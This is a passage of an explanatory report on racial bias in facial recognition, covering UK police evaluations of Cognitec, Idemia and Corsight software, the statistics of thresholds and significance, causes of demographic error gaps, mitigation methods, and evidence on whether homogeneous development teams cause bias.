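Suppose the software would falsely match 5% of Black women at a threshold of 0.9. The chance that a random sample of 60 Black women includes none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. That is just below the usual 5% cutoff, so a test of 60 women with no false matches barely rules out a true share of 5%. If the true share were 2%, about 30% of such tests would find no false matches. In general, zero errors in *n* independent trials rules out, with 95% confidence, only error rates above roughly 3 ÷ *n*.

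Each woman was the subject of about ten searches. These were not independent, because a woman who resembles someone in the database in one photograph will tend to do so in the next. If they were, we could set *n* at about 590 and rule out rates above 0.5%. As it is, the limit lies somewhere between 0.5% and 5%. Even 0.5% is more than ten times the White rate at the laxer threshold of 0.8.

### The replacement algorithm

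The Home Office plans to use software from the French company Idemia in its new facial matching service. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) repeated the test with the same volunteers and photographs. On Idemia's scale, the highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for the right person was 3,981. Any threshold between the two gave a TPIR of 100% and an FPIR of 0% for every group, so the laboratory judged the software equitable in that range.

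This is a much better result than Cognitec's, but zero errors in a test doesn't prove that the true error rate is zero. The laboratory also found the safe range from these volunteers' scores. Different people, worse photographs or a larger database could produce scores inside it.

The comparison is fairer at lower thresholds, where Idemia's software does produce false positives. When its overall FPIR is 2.0%, the rate is 1.5% for White people and 2.4% for both Asian and Black people. At a similar overall FPIR of 2.7%, Cognitec's rates are 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Idemia's gap is clearly narrower, but whether any gap remains is less clear. When Idemia's overall FPIR is 5%, the rate is still 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, though the laboratory found the differences between ethnic groups not statistically significant. Idemia's software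 also misses some groups more than others at very strict thresholds. When its overall TPIR is 95%, it finds 97.4% of Asian people, 95.2% of White people and 92.5% of Black people.

### Who is searched for

In a retrospective search, a false match puts the person whose photograph is in the database at risk. So the laboratory also counted whose faces the Cognitec software returned as the top candidate when the person being searched for was not in the database.

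With searches spread evenly over the six groups and no threshold, Black women made up 20% of these wrong candidates and White men 13%. With a threshold of 0.7, Black women made up 37% and White men 4%. The threshold still helped both groups, because only 34% of searches then returned anyone. Per 100 searches, the number of people wrongly put first fell from 20 to about 13 for Black women, and from 13 to between one and two for White men.

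The laboratory then changed the mix of people searched for to match arrest numbers, which made White men 69% of searches and Black women 1%. At the same threshold, Black women's share of the wrong top candidates fell from 37% to 9%, and White men's share rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people searched for can affect equitability more than algorithmic bias does.

That is true of who appears on the candidate lists, but the bias remains. Black women are about nine times as common among the wrong candidates as among the people searched for, while White men are less than half as common. The mix of people searched for also partly depends on whom the police choose to pursue, so it is not neutral.

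### Why "not significant" does not mean "no difference"

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024, with Apollo 4 software from the Israeli company Corsight. The force set the match threshold at 55 out of 100. Its early paperwork had promised a threshold of 0.6 or above, a figure from tests of a different company's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Corsight's software scores faces on a different scale, so that figure could not show what threshold would be fair for it.

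The force commissioned two studies, which appeared to disagree. The National Physical Laboratory replayed street video from London and Cardiff in which the 401 volunteers had each walked past the cameras about ten times. The laboratory found no statistically significant racial difference at a match threshold of 55. Researchers at the University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past working police cameras in Chelmsford and found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black people correctly than others.

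A result is conventionally "statistically significant" if a difference at least that large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance when no real difference exists. The laboratory's own figures for Corsight show how a real gap could fail that test:

| Threshold | TPIR, Black | TPIR, White | Gap (percentage points) | Ethnic differences significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 90.8% | 87.6% | 3.2 | No |
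| 40 | 97.4% | 94.2% | 3.2 | Yes |

The gap is the same at both thresholds, but it is statistically significant only at 40, because individual volunteers' results vary less there and the averages are therefore more precise. Given the published margins of error, the true gap at 55 could plausibly range from one point in favour of White people to seven points in favour of Black people. If it were 3.2 points, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in three.

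False alerts were rarer still at 55, with seven from three people. The published rates imply that one Black woman set off five of them, on about half of her walks. The laboratory rightly says that seven is too few to show a racial difference. At 50 there were 21 false alerts, and the FPIR was 1.71% for Black people and zero for White people, a significant difference. Raising the threshold from 50 to 55 therefore prevented most of the false alerts, but it also made it harder to tell whether the remaining ones affect some racial groups more than others.

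The laboratory nevertheless treats a lack of statistical significance as evidence that software is "equitable". For live recognition it adds a more useful standard from police guidance, that the FPIR should be below one in 1,000. At a threshold of 50, the expected rate for Black women is about one in 375 with a watchlist of 18,000 and one in 3,750 with a watchlist of 1,800, so the laboratory judged the same setting unfair with the longer list and fair with the shorter one. It found that raising Corsight's threshold by 3.5 points halves the FPIR, so a watchlist ten times as long needs a threshold about 12 points higher to keep the same rate.

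### What the Cambridge study adds

The two studies tested the software under very different conditions. At a threshold of 55, it identified 50.7% of the people on the watchlist in Chelmsford, according to Biometric Update, compared with 89% in the laboratory's test. The force's own review, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), puts the Cambridge gap at about ten more Black people than White people identified per 100 of each.

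A gap of ten points is hard to reconcile with the laboratory's data, so the laboratory's smaller sample probably doesn't fully explain why the two results differ. One possibility is that a difference in scores has more effect when a system finds only half of people than when it finds nearly everyone, because many more people score close to the threshold. The weather or the street may also partly explain the laboratory's gap, because more of its Black volunteers walked on the day when the cameras worked best. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public bodies in Essex, told the force not to ignore either result and suggested asking the two teams together why the results differed.

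The Cambridge team also recorded six false matches. Four were of Black people, who made up 23.8% of the observations. Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias* quotes the researchers as calling this imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone" but suggestive rather than conclusive. If the six matches were independent, chance alone would produce four or more involving Black people about 3% of the time. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* still states that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. More accurately, both studies found more false matches among Black people, but neither had enough false matches to settle whether the disparity at a threshold of 55 is real.

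### The pause and the restart

Essex Police stopped using the cameras on 26 August 2025. Jennings attributes the pause to three false alerts in the preceding nine days, and also lists it among the responses to the Cambridge study. In Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the force cites only the potential bias.

One of the three alerts shows that a false alert in use can score well above any seen in testing. In the laboratory's test, no false alert scored above 61, even with 180,000 photographs on the watchlist. On 26 August, with a far shorter list, the system wrongly matched a passer-by to a missing child with a score of 75. The child's photograph was a large file but showed the face from the side. None of the thresholds the force was considering would have prevented the error.

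The supplier then made the system reject small faces and adjusted the algorithm to reduce the gap in correct identifications. Jennings's evidence for the second improvement is the supplier's own confirmation. Cambridge had suggested a threshold below 55, but the force kept it at 55 on the advice of Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser. Taylor calculated that lowering it to 51 would raise the correct identification rate by 1.7 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 0.23 points, and doubted this was worthwhile.

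Deployments resumed in April 2026. The cameras then scanned 353,000 faces without a false match, according to supplier figures reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. At the laboratory's estimated rate of one false match per 57,000 faces for a watchlist of 1,800, there would have been about six. The improvements may explain the difference, but so may the makeup of the crowd. More than a quarter of the laboratory's volunteers were Black, and at a threshold of 55 it recorded no false alerts for White people, so a mostly White crowd should produce fewer false matches than the laboratory estimated.

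### Is a better hit rate for one group unfair?

Matt Bland, one of the Cambridge researchers, thinks the gap in correct identifications needs investigating. He told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender who walks past the Essex cameras is more likely to be identified if he is Black. If 100 wanted Black people and 100 wanted White people walk past, the police get the chance to stop ten more Black people than White people.

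The counterargument is that nobody has a right to escape a lawful arrest, so a correct identification wrongs no one. Essex Police treats false identification as the central concern, and the laboratory agrees that false alerts generally matter more to the people affected. Watchlists also include missing people, who benefit from being found, so in their case the Cambridge result would put White people at a disadvantage.

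Even correct matches can contribute to unequal policing. If police enforce the same law more effectively against one race, its members are penalised more often for the same conduct. The effect grows if that race is also overrepresented on the watchlist. Essex Police does not routinely record the ethnic make-up of its watchlists, so it can't routinely measure the combined effect.

This harm is smaller than the harm of stopping innocent people, so it is worth doing less to remove it. In the laboratory's test, the gap in correct identifications between Black and White people stayed at three to four percentage points at every threshold from 63 down to 40, although the force suggests that a lower threshold may reduce it. Over the same range, with the full 180,000 photographs, the FPIR rose from zero to 7.0% for Black people but only to 0.3% for White people. Lowering the threshold would therefore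 expose many more innocent Black people to false alerts without making correct identifications more equal. Better camera positions and lighting look more promising, since the TPIR varied more between days of filming, from 84% to 93%, than between ethnic groups.

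## Why face recognition errs more on some groups, and what reduces the gap

People usually give three explanations for the racial gaps in face recognition: developers train the software on too few faces of some groups, cameras record some people less well, and operators apply one match threshold to everyone. All three can be true at once, so the useful evidence comes from experiments that change one factor and hold the others fixed.

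### How one threshold produces two error rates

Suppose software compares 100,000 pairs of strangers from group A and another 100,000 from group B. In both groups the similarity scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, but the average score is 0.10 in group A and 0.15 in group B. The scores would fall like this:

| Similarity score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 84,134 | 69,146 |
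| 0.20 to 0.30 | 13,591 | 24,173 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 2,140 | 6,060 |
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 132 | 598 |
| 0.50 or more | 3 | 23 |

At a threshold of 0.50, group B has about seven times as many false positives as group A, although the two curves mostly overlap. At 0.40, group B would have 621 false positives and group A would have 135, a ratio of less than five. A stricter threshold therefore reduces false positives in both groups but can increase the ratio between them. To bring group B's rate down to group A's, the operator would need a threshold of 0.55 for group B.

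Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms*, found this kind of shift in real software when they tested four algorithms on East Asian and Caucasian faces photographed under the same conditions at one university. All four needed a higher threshold for East Asian faces to reach the same false positive rate. A common measure of accuracy, the chance that a random same-person pair scores higher than a random pair of strangers, did not reveal the problem. For the newest algorithm, it was 0.9997 for Caucasian faces and 0.9999 for East Asian faces, but at the strict settings that real systems use, the same algorithm was more accurate for Caucasian faces.

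The threshold can't explain why strangers in one group score higher in the first place.

### Why unfamiliar faces score alike

Developers train a network to tell apart the people in a training set, and the network learns whichever facial measurements help. In a set of 9,900 white people and 100 East Asian people, the features that mark a face as East Asian already separate each of the 100 from 99% of the set, so the network gains little by learning what distinguishes the 100 from one another. In use, it will then represent East Asian strangers with similar numbers and give them high similarity scores. *Towards Inclusive Face Recognition Through Synthetic Ethnicity Alteration* (2024) quotes an earlier study by Wang and colleagues, which concluded that networks trained mostly on Caucasian faces "discard useful information for discerning non-Caucasian faces".

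Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), in *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, trained the same network on all 15 combinations of four groups (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian), with 7,000 people in each group. They then measured how tightly each network bunched faces by race, using an index that compares the distance between groups with the spread inside them. For African and Asian faces, the index was 158 when the network had trained on those two groups and 2,323 when it had trained only on the other two. For each of the six possible pairs of groups, the index was at least twice as high when the network had trained only on the other two groups.

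Kolla and Savadamuthu also measured the distance within which 0.1% of pairs of faces from different people fell. This distance was largest for the groups a network had trained on, which means the network had learned to spread those faces farther apart. A network trained on 76% Caucasian faces spread Caucasian faces the most, while the network trained equally on all four groups spread each group about equally.

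### The developer's region

Outsiders usually can't inspect a vendor's training data, but they can compare algorithms by where the vendor is based. Cavazos and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Phillips and colleagues that combined eight Western algorithms into one and five East Asian algorithms into another. The Western combination was more accurate on Caucasian faces, and the East Asian one was more accurate on East Asian faces. NIST's 2019 finding that some Chinese algorithms did not have high false positive rates for East Asian faces fits this pattern.

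Neither result proves that training data is the cause. The researchers in 2011 did not know how the algorithms worked or what data their developers had used, and Grother and colleagues allow for "some other factor intrinsic to the development". That factor could be the make-up of the development team, which also tends to vary by region.

An experiment that changes only the training data can separate these explanations. In an early study that Cavazos and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model mostly on Caucasian faces, with a minority of Asian faces, and then reversed the proportions. Both times, it identified the majority group more accurately. The developers and the model were the same both times, so the difference must have come from the data. That model was far simpler than current ones, but Kolla and Savadamuthu apply the same logic to a modern network.

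Training data is probably not the whole cause. In 2012, Klare and colleagues tested six algorithms, including two that did not learn from data, and all six did worse on Black faces. When they trained another of the six equally on all groups, the gap narrowed but did not close. However, an earlier study had found no racial gap in algorithms with preset features, so the evidence on untrained software is mixed.

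### What balanced training achieves

The table shows how often Kolla and Savadamuthu's networks were wrong about whether two photographs showed the same person. The last column is for a network trained on the much larger set that was 76% Caucasian.

| Group tested | Trained equally on all four groups | Trained on the other three groups only | Larger, mostly Caucasian set |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 5.2% | 17.0% | 3.3% |
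| Asian | 5.6% | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Caucasian | 3.0% | 7.9% | 1.0% |
| Indian | 4.5% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Leaving a group out of training makes recognition less accurate for that group. Without African faces in training, the error rate for African faces more than tripled, while the rates for the other three groups rose by only about one percentage point, so the smaller training set can't explain most of the increase for African faces. Kolla and Savadamuthu suggest that African faces are affected most because they resemble the other groups least, which leaves the network nothing similar to learn from. Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, found a similar pattern in the earlier step of locating a face in an image. Leaving Black people out of training increased the disparity more than leaving out any other group.

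With equal numbers from each group, the error rate for Asian faces was still almost twice that for Caucasian faces. The larger, unbalanced set produced fewer errors for every group, but the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates was larger, at 3.7. Kolla and Savadamuthu measure bias by the standard deviation of the four groups' accuracies, which is almost the same for the two sets (1.13 and 1.16) and so does not reflect this difference.

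The larger set's error rates may also be artificially low. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, excluded a model trained on a version of the same collection because its training data included people from the test photographs.

All these error rates were measured using the best threshold for each group, which real systems don't use. In *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) used one threshold for everybody. They scored inequality from 0, when all groups have the same error rate, to 1, when one group has all the errors. On the test collection Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW), inequality in false positives was 0.82 after unbalanced training and 0.44 after balanced training. On another, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW), it was 0.64 both times.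 Balanced training made false negatives less equal in both tests. So balanced training can reduce the gap in false positives, which is the gap that matters most in a police search, but not reliably.

### Can an unbalanced set be fairer?

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) argue that racial balance in the training data is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for equal results. They trained networks on 89 racial mixes of 5,000 people each. With equal shares of all four groups, the variance between the groups' accuracies was 13.5. With 30% African faces and 23.3% from each of the other three groups, it fell to 8.2, and average accuracy stayed at 74.8%.

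That improvement may be partly luck. Two mixes with African shares between 25% and 30% had variances of 10.4 and 12.2, so small changes in the mix moved the result without a clear trend. Low variance can also come from the software getting worse for the group it recognizes best. When Kolla and Savadamuthu left out Caucasian faces, their measure of bias was slightly lower than with the balanced set, but accuracy fell for all four groups.

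The two teams also disagree about Asian faces, although they drew on the same training and test collections. Gwilliam and colleagues' main network recognised Asian faces better after training only on African faces (75.0%) than after training only on Asian ones (71.8%). Kolla and Savadamuthu found the opposite, with 78.8% after training on African faces and 89.2% after training on Asian ones. Differences in how tightly the pictures were cropped may explain the disagreement, and may be mistaken for an effect of race. Gwilliam and colleagues noticed that Asian faces filled more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs, while Kolla and Savadamuthu cropped and aligned every face before training.

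Kolla and Savadamuthu estimate that women make up only 1.6% of the African faces in the RFW test photographs, compared with 26% to 32% in the other groups. Since NIST found more false positives among women, RFW probably overstates how accurate software is on African faces.

Counting people may be the wrong way to define balance. In *Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories*, Neto, Damer and colleagues (2025) used software to score how strongly each face showed the traits of its labelled group, and found that training sets with equal numbers of people from each group were unbalanced on this scale. They then removed the lowest-scoring people from the weakest groups. Networks trained on the remaining faces were consistently fairer than networks trained on equal-headcount sets of the same size. But the method may discard people whose appearance fits no single category, such as many people of mixed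 heritage, and the network may then work less well for them.

### Exposure, skin and hair

A camera that sets its exposure by the whole scene can leave a dark-skinned face too dark or a light-skinned face too bright, and the photograph loses detail either way. Cavazos and colleagues describe a study by Cook and colleagues in which 11 commercial systems photographed and matched 363 people. Of the characteristics tested, skin reflectance (how much light the skin reflects) had the largest effect. For people with darker skin, the systems took longer to capture a photograph and gave lower match scores to pairs of photographs of the same person.

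When two photos of the same person score lower, the system misses more matches, which helps explain why NIST's false negative results differed between hurried border pictures and well-lit mugshots. Poor exposure explains the gaps in false positives less well, since NIST found them even in good portraits. Krishnapriya and colleagues, whose work Kolla and Savadamuthu review, found no clear evidence that darker skin itself raises the false positive rate. They also found that testing only photographs that met passport standards improved accuracy for both African American and Caucasian faces, but differences in image quality explained only part of the racial gap.

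Facial hair can also change accuracy significantly for both African American and Caucasian men, even when the model is trained on data with balanced facial hairstyles, according to *Can the accuracy bias by facial hairstyle be reduced through balancing the training data?* (2024). If two groups in a test wear beards at different rates, some of the accuracy gap between them may come from the beards.

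### What happens when the image gets worse

Police often search with a frame from a security camera, so it matters whether gaps grow as image quality falls. Cavazos and colleagues sorted their photographs by difficulty. Their two best networks showed almost no racial gap on the easy and medium pairs, but on the hardest pairs, both did worse with East Asian faces.

Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, tested this on a larger scale in November 2026. An image generator depicted 4,991 invented people from 18 ancestry groups, first in passport photographs and then in everyday scenes. Geradts degraded the scenes to resemble security camera stills, with faces as small as 32 pixels wide, and simulated video. Eight recognition systems, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use, then compared the images.

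The groups hardly differed on passport photographs. On stills and video, South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean faces had two to three times the average false positive rate, while European faces had almost no false positives. Geradts had degraded every group's images in the same way. Correcting for image quality, age, sex and features such as glasses reduced the effect of ancestry on scores for pairs of strangers only from 0.42 to 0.35 standard deviations, so differences in quality explained little of the gap.

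The equal results on passport photographs are weaker evidence of equal treatment than they appear, because Geradts had removed any invented person whose passport portrait looked too much like another's. With one generator, this removed 70% of the West African candidates but only 26% of the Northern European ones, so the filter took out many of the lookalikes that cause false positives, and more of them from the West African group. On real photographs from the FairFace collection, seven of the systems already had 2.8 to 3.6 times as many false positives for the worst-affected group as for the least affected. Degrading the images raised this ratio only to between 3.2 and 3.9, so blur seems to widen an existing gap.

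The synthetic test is better at showing which groups are at risk than how large the risk is. Tests on real faces ranked the groups in broadly the same order, but using a second image generator roughly halved one of the main measures of bias.

That measure concerns the likelihood ratio, which a forensic expert may report in court. It is how many times more probable a score is if two images show the same person than if they show different people. When Geradts converted everyone's scores with one formula, the formula overstated this evidence for the worst-affected groups and understated it for European faces, with about a fivefold difference between the extremes.

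*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) tested one network on 547,519 video frames of 5,103 Brazilian politicians, who had declared their own race in official records. The categories include *parda*, a term with no close English equivalent that 45% of Brazilians choose. On easy and medium frames, the network picked the right person out of 70,861 portraits about 99% of the time or more, with little difference between groups. On hard frames, it succeeded only 19% of the time, doing best on white politicians, less well on black and *parda* ones, and worst on those who had declared themselves yellow or indigenous.

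However, Diano and colleagues defined a "hard" frame as one that scored 0.30 or less against the same person's portrait. Easy frames are therefore ones the software already recognises well, so near-perfect results on them are almost automatic for every group. The share of each group's frames that were hard would be more informative. The comparison also covers only searches for people in the database, so it measures missed identifications, not the risk of wrongly matching an innocent stranger.

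### Better photographs and better data

The simplest fix is to take better pictures. Grother and colleagues recommend research into cameras that detect the face and set the exposure for it. Such cameras should reduce false negatives, but they can't improve existing security camera images. Software that rejects poor photographs can also introduce its own bias. Grother and colleagues cite a passport photo checker that rejected an Asian man's picture because it classified his eyes as closed.

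Developers can also add training data. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 10 images each of 2,500 people per group, then added 12,500 images to one group, either as five more images of each existing person or as 10 images each of 1,250 new people. Adding images of existing people nearly always improved accuracy more. Extra images of Caucasian faces improved accuracy on African and Caucasian faces almost equally. However, collecting images of real faces is expensive, and European data protection law requires a specific legal basis for using biometric data to identify people.

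### Training the network to separate lookalikes

Standard training pulls each photograph towards a central point for that person and pushes it away from other people's central points. But in use, the software compares photographs with each other, and the few strangers who look most alike cause the false positives. Linghu and colleagues changed the training to target them:

1. Fill each training batch with faces from every ethnic group, including several photographs of the same person.
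2. For each face, find the ten most similar faces of other people from the same ethnic group.
3. Apply the standard training penalty, plus a second one that is lower when photographs of the same person are close together and the ten lookalikes are far away.

For a face *a* and another photograph *p* of the same person, the second penalty is:

- penalty = −log( e^(64 × similarity of *a* and *p*) ÷ sum of e^(64 × similarity of *a* and *x*) )

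The sum covers every *x* among the same-person photographs and the ten lookalikes, and the penalty is the average over all the same-person photographs. Because of the exponent, a stranger with a similarity of 0.5 has about 600 times the weight of one with 0.4. Training therefore acts mainly on the closest lookalikes, which lie at the far end of the bell curve.

The table compares this method with standard training. Both used the same racially balanced training set.

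| Network and test | True matches found, standard | True matches found, new method | False positive inequality, standard | False positive inequality, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, RFW | 74.1% | 74.7% | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Larger, RFW | 75.4% | 75.8% | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Smaller, BFW | 76.6% | 77.4% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Larger, BFW | 78.0% | 79.9% | 0.64 | 0.34 |

The method improved every figure in the table, but some of the gains are fragile. The RFW inequality scores move in steps of about 0.06, as the formula would give if the test had produced only 11 false positives across all four groups. If so, the fall from 0.64 to 0.58 could come from a single false positive moving from one group to another. The method adds less than 1% to training time. It requires ethnic labels for the training photographs, which the largest collections lack, but not for the people it is later used on.

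Under standard training, the larger network was more accurate than the smaller one but also performed less equally across groups. Geradts found something similar. The newest system was the most accurate on stills but had the largest gap between groups on video. Buyers therefore can't assume an upgrade will make their system fairer.

### Adjusting the scores

Score normalisation corrects the scores without retraining the network. The software compares the probe image with a fixed set of other people's faces, called a cohort, and calculates:

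- adjusted score = (original score − average cohort score) ÷ standard deviation of cohort scores

In the example at the start of this section, a raw score of 0.50 becomes 4.0 for group A and 3.5 for group B if each person's cohort scores follow their own group's curve. A single threshold of 4.0 would then give both groups the same false positive rate.

To choose a cohort from the person's own group, the operator must know or guess that group. Geradts avoided this by comparing each probe image with 600 faces of mixed origin and using only the 100 highest scores. Those 100 faces probably come mostly from the person's own group, even though nobody has labelled them. On real faces at security camera quality, this reduced the ratio between the worst-affected and least-affected groups from 3.2–3.9 to 1.8–2.3.

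The same adjustment also made some forensic evidence less safe. On a separate set of real surveillance images, it gave 4% to 7% of pairs showing different people a likelihood ratio that favoured a match, compared with 0.5% under normal use of the whole cohort. However, using the whole cohort narrows the racial gap less. In Linghu and colleagues' tests of the smaller network on RFW, score normalisation did at least as well as their training method, but it requires extra comparisons.

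### Different thresholds for different groups

An operator who finds too many false positives in one group can raise the threshold for everyone. Suppose that same-person scores in the earlier example average 0.75 in both groups, with the same spread as before. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 would bring group B's false positives down to the intended rate, but the share of true matches missed would rise from 0.6% to 2.3% in both groups, including group A, whose false positive rate was already acceptable.

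Setting a separate threshold for each group would avoid that drawback, but Grother and colleagues reject the idea for border control. The gate would have to read the holder's group from the passport. If criminals learned that some countries' passports triggered a lower threshold, those passports would become more valuable to steal. The operator would also have to work out each threshold and keep it up to date.

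In a police search, the person in the probe image is unknown, so there may be no document to read. A person or software would have to guess the unknown person's race from a face that may be blurred, and if the guess were wrong, the system would apply the wrong threshold. People of mixed heritage may not fit any available group. Two suspects with the same score could also be treated differently because of their race, which is hard to defend even if the aim is to equalize their risk of error.

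Geradts rejects using a separate formula for each group to convert scores into likelihood ratios, for similar reasons. The expert would have to establish the suspect's group and then use it to calculate the strength of the evidence against them. Separate formulas also did not improve overall performance in Geradts's tests.

Grother and colleagues suggest requiring an iris match as well as a face match, because a US government study found that false iris matches were no more common between people of the same race, sex and age than between other people. This could work at a border gate, but cameras rarely capture a usable iris from across a street.

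Testing whether a fix works requires racial labels, even if the fix itself does not use race. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk face recognition systems to examine their data for bias, but the EU's data protection law restricts the use of the real faces they would need. Geradts proposes using synthetic faces to partly avoid this problem, with at least one set of real faces to check the results.

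## Whether homogeneous development teams cause the bias

Training data causes part of the racial gap in face recognition, and people choose that data. Many critics therefore trace the bias to the people who build AI systems, few of whom are women and even fewer of whom are Black.

A team whose members have similar backgrounds could cause bias in at least four ways. They may not think to test the software on faces or dialects unlike their own, may train it on whatever data is easiest to get, may label the data from a single viewpoint, or may overrule a colleague who objects. These problems need different remedies. For example, a written test plan can include the faces and dialects a team would otherwise overlook, but it doesn't help a colleague whose manager ignores the results.

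### The case for the claim

In *When the Robot Doesn't See Dark Skin*, a 2018 New York Times article, Buolamwini recalls that face detection software could not find her dark-skinned face when she was a student, so she used her white roommate's face to finish the assignment. Later, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she wore a white mask so that another program would detect her. She blames the "priorities and prejudices" of the people who design such systems.

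Buolamwini's story shows how quickly someone notices a failure that affects them. It can't show that the designers' identity caused the failure, because a mixed team using the same photographs might have built software with the same fault. In *Artificial intelligence has a problem with gender and racial bias*, she also points to training images of mostly light-skinned men.

*Discriminating Systems* (West, Whittaker and Crawford, 2019), a report from the AI Now Institute at New York University, makes the strongest version of the argument. It describes a "feedback loop" between discriminatory workplaces and discriminatory tools. A handful of companies and university laboratories, whose staff are mostly white, affluent and male, build nearly all large AI systems. These systems reinforce a narrow idea of who is normal and harm the same groups that the industry underpays, harasses and drives out.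 The report concludes that trying to fix biases one at a time is "an exercise in futility".

One example is an experimental Amazon tool that ranked job applicants by comparing them with people the company had hired before. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers found the problem and tried to fix it, but the company dropped the tool when they could not guarantee that it was unbiased. The bias came from data that the company's own past hiring had produced. The example doesn't show that a more mixed group of engineers would have built a fairer tool.

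"Futility" is also too strong a word. Microsoft improved its gender classifier after Gender Shades, although West and colleagues report that only 4% of its workforce was Black in 2019. But two Black women from outside the product team, Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, exposed the problem. This suggests that people from affected groups are useful as testers even if they don't write the software.

### Who works in AI

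The newest workforce figures break down AI roles by gender but not by race. Carrier Management (2026) reports LinkedIn data from about 15,000 companies in 27 countries, in which women held 27% of AI roles at AI companies and 31% at other companies.

Figures on race are older and less consistent. A Georgetown University analysis of 2022 US census data, cited in Eco-Business's *Tech’s diversity crisis is baking bias into AI systems*, found that Black workers held about 8% of technical AI jobs. Hispanic workers held about 9%, compared with more than 18% of all US jobs. CSET, a research centre at the same university, has also published a figure of 11.8% for Black workers in the "AI tech workforce". The figures probably differ because they define the workforce differently. *Discriminating Systems* gives lower figures for Black workers, 2.5% at Google and 4% at Facebook, but these cover all employees,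 not just those who work on AI.

None of these numbers measures the makeup of the team behind a particular product. If a company picked ten people at random from a workforce that was 8% Black, the team would have no Black members about 43% of the time. Companies don't pick teams at random, so the actual share of teams with no Black members could be higher or lower.

### What a mixed team would notice

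People who build AI systems often say mixed teams catch more problems. For *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026) interviewed 25 people on four projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal. One project translated sign language, and interviewees said working with a deaf colleague had made the team rethink the design. Another interviewee described adding people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches of skin, to a dataset because standard models had failed to represent them.

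These accounts make the mechanism plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether the resulting software was less biased. Twenty of the 25 interviewees were White and one was Black. The researchers also acknowledge that interviewees may have given socially desirable answers because they were not anonymous. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (de Souza Santos, Magalhães and Spinola, 2026) lists homogeneous teams and ad hoc testing among six warning signs of bias, but it adds little independent support because it appears to draw on the same projects and 25 interviewees.

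A mixed team is also much more likely to notice some errors than others. The team will quickly notice if a detector can't find a colleague's face, but false positives are usually too rare to notice in casual use. Suppose the software falsely matches 0.1% of pairs of Black women, ten times its rate for white men. If a Black woman on the team compared her photograph with those of 100 other Black women, she would see no false match about 90% of the time. Only a large, planned test would reveal the gap, and any team can run one. Team composition is therefore a better explanation for undetected faces than for the false matches that put innocent people at risk in police searches.

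### An experiment with 400 programmers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), a randomised experiment, provides the best direct evidence. It tested for bias by sex in predicted maths scores, so its results don't directly apply to race or facial recognition.

About 400 machine learning engineers each wrote a program to predict people's maths test scores from the kind of information found on a job application. Roughly 80% of the engineers were taking a university machine learning course, and the rest were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real scores the researchers knew. The researchers also gave the programs pairs of applicants who were identical except for sex.

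The researchers assigned each engineer at random to one of four conditions:

1. A "dataset of convenience", in which the selection of people was biased against women. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019), in *Biased Programmers?*, the plan they registered in advance, treat this as the control group.
2. Representative data.
3. The biased data, with a reminder that it might be biased.
4. The biased data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free guide to correcting for biased samples.

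Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. A third of the benefit of better data came from the engineers' behaviour, because engineers with better data worked longer and responded more to incentives. Reminders made the programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less scattered rather than by reducing the bias. The technical guide helped the engineers who understood it, but most of those who received it did not follow its advice, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

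The researchers found no evidence that women or members of minorities wrote less biased programs, or that engineers did so if they showed less bias in a psychological test of how strongly they associated gender with careers. The technology news site VentureBeat first covered the study under a headline calling white men the worst at reducing AI bias, and later corrected the headline.

The result is more informative about women than about Black programmers. Women made up 29% of the engineers, or about 115 people. Only about 5% were Black or Latino, or around 20 people, with about five in each condition. The study could have missed a substantial difference between a group that small and the others.

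The experiment also excluded most of the ways a team's make-up might matter. The researchers chose the data, the quantity to predict and the test, and they rewarded accuracy on a representative population. Each engineer worked alone, so nobody could overrule anyone. With everything else fixed, programmers' identity seems to have little effect on their code. But data mattered most, so it is more important to know whether a different team would have picked better data, and the study didn't test that.

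### Why mixed groups could still help

Cowgill and colleagues also found that programmers from the same demographic group, particularly men, tended to make similar errors. Averaging predictions from a man's program and a woman's program was therefore more accurate than averaging predictions from two men's programs, even though neither sex wrote less biased programs.

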